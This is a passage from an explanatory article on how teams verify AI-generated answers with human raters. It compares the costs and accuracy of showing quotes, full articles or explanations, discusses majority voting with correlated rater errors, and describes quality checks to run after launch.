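Each option is cheapest in at least one row, even though the raters are the same in every row. Paragraphs are cheapest when missed errors are expensive and false rejections are cheap to fix. The whole article is cheapest when both mistakes are fairly expensive, but its $13 advantage over paragraphs in the fourth row is far too small to trust, given how uncertain the rates are. Explanations are cheapest only in a narrow range where a missed error costs a few dollars.

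Giving raters a paragraph instead of the article saves about 13 seconds per judgment, worth 4 cents at this wage. Software can retrieve a paragraph for less than 4 cents, but a person who spends 30 seconds choosing one costs 10 cents. Quotes that people select are therefore worth the cost only if they also prevent enough mistakes to make up the difference, or if several raters use the same quote.

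### More quotes or more raters

A team could instead pay several people to judge each answer and keep the majority verdict. Suppose an odd number of raters, *n*, are each right with probability *a* and make mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability:

*P* = Σ [*n*! ÷ (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* raters are right. For three raters, the formula simplifies to 3*a*² − 2*a*³. If each rater is right 75.1% of the time, a majority of three is right 84.5% of the time and a majority of five 89.8%.

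Real raters fall short of this because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the hard sentences in the DeepMind study, raters with quotes were 75.1% accurate individually and 84.5% accurate by majority vote, which is what three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would achieve. But each verdict probably rested on four or five ratings, because Jain and colleagues collected an average of 6.4 per sentence and trimmed them to match an earlier wave that averaged 5.5.

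The shortfall also occurs without quotes. When practiced raters judged the whole collection without help, they were right 82.7% of the time individually and 85.8% by majority, with about 3.6 ratings per sentence. A majority vote of three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would be right 92% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes such correlated errors to common causes, including shared evidence, ways of thinking, and conditions such as noise or heat.

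The sample-size correction for correlated judgments by one rater has a counterpart for correlated raters. According to *Odds Law* (2026), *n* of them are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)γ]

Here γ is the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. The effective number of independent raters can't exceed 1/γ, however many a team hires. If five DeepMind raters were worth three independent ones, γ was about 0.17 and the limit is about six. AI judges' errors can be much more correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were worth only 2.2 independent votes.

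The DeepMind results allow an approximate comparison between showing quotes and adding raters. With practiced raters, accuracy on the whole collection was 89.7% when the AI judged the confident cases and one unaided person judged each hard sentence. It was 89.9% when that person saw quotes, and 90.3% when a majority vote of unaided people replaced the single rater. Because hard sentences make up 15% of the collection, accuracy on them rose by about 1 point with quotes and 4 points with voting. Voting required more than three times as many ratings.

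Quotes did better with less practiced raters. They raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences to 73.3%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of five unaided raters in an earlier wave. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, but one rater with quotes did no worse than five without them, and would cost less than half as much even if quotes doubled the time per sentence.

Teams can also combine quotes with voting, but accuracy is further limited if all raters see the same quote. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. The same reasoning applies to raters who see only a quote. Suppose the quote points the right way for 90% of answers and each rater interprets it correctly 85% of the time.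 One rater is then right 78% of the time, three raters 85% and five raters 88%, but no number of raters can exceed 90%. If the raters' mistakes were independent, five raters would reach 93%. An additional rater is therefore likely to add more by working from the whole document, or from a different quote, than by seeing the same one.

Voting can even reduce the number of errors caught. It improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time, and raters can meet that condition overall but fail it on one kind of item, such as wrong answers. Raters who read AI explanations caught about 40% of wrong answers. If three such raters voted independently, their majority would catch only 35%. They would take a combined 76 seconds per answer, while one person with the whole article takes 46 seconds and catches 74%.

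Where voting does help, a team can use fewer ratings by asking a third person only if the first two disagree. The verdict is always the same as with three votes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyzes this procedure. If raters are right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, it takes an average of about 2.4 ratings per answer instead of 3, and fewer if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

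### Checks to run after launch

Asking raters what they think of the quotes can't replace measuring what they accept. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust in the AI that gave the answers correlated with acceptance (*r* = 0.57), but their trust in the supporting information did not (*r* = 0.06). A team can learn more by building four checks into its ordinary work.

To check whether raters have begun to let errors through, the team can mix answers it knows to be wrong into the normal flow and track the share that raters reject. It removes these items from the data afterwards. The planted answers mustn't stand out, so Irons and colleagues edited theirs to match the format and level of detail of the right answers. If raters reject about 80% of 100 planted answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in the rejection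 rate but not a slow decline.

The team can test whether raters respond to a quote's content or merely to its presence by attaching genuine but irrelevant excerpts to some of the answers. A rater judging whether the quote supports the answer should reject these pairs, and a rater judging whether the answer is true should look for other evidence or answer "can't tell". Some of these answers should be wrong, because a rater who already knows that an answer is true may reasonably accept it despite a useless quote.

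To check whether quotes are still improving results, the team withholds them from a small random share of items and compares those items with the rest over the same weeks. Without this comparison, the team could credit quotes with gains that came from practice or easier answers, or blame them for a decline that has another cause.

Finally, the team should repeat the whole comparison as raters gain practice, and again whenever the AI or the quote selector changes. This would show whether the benefit has worn off, as it did for the practiced DeepMind raters. It would also help catch a choice that looked good only in the pilot. A team that picks the best of several quote formats in one small pilot should expect that format to do somewhat worse on new answers. Jain and colleagues took a similar risk when they chose the confidence level below which people took over from the AI. They chose it using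 the same sentences on which they reported its success, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it.
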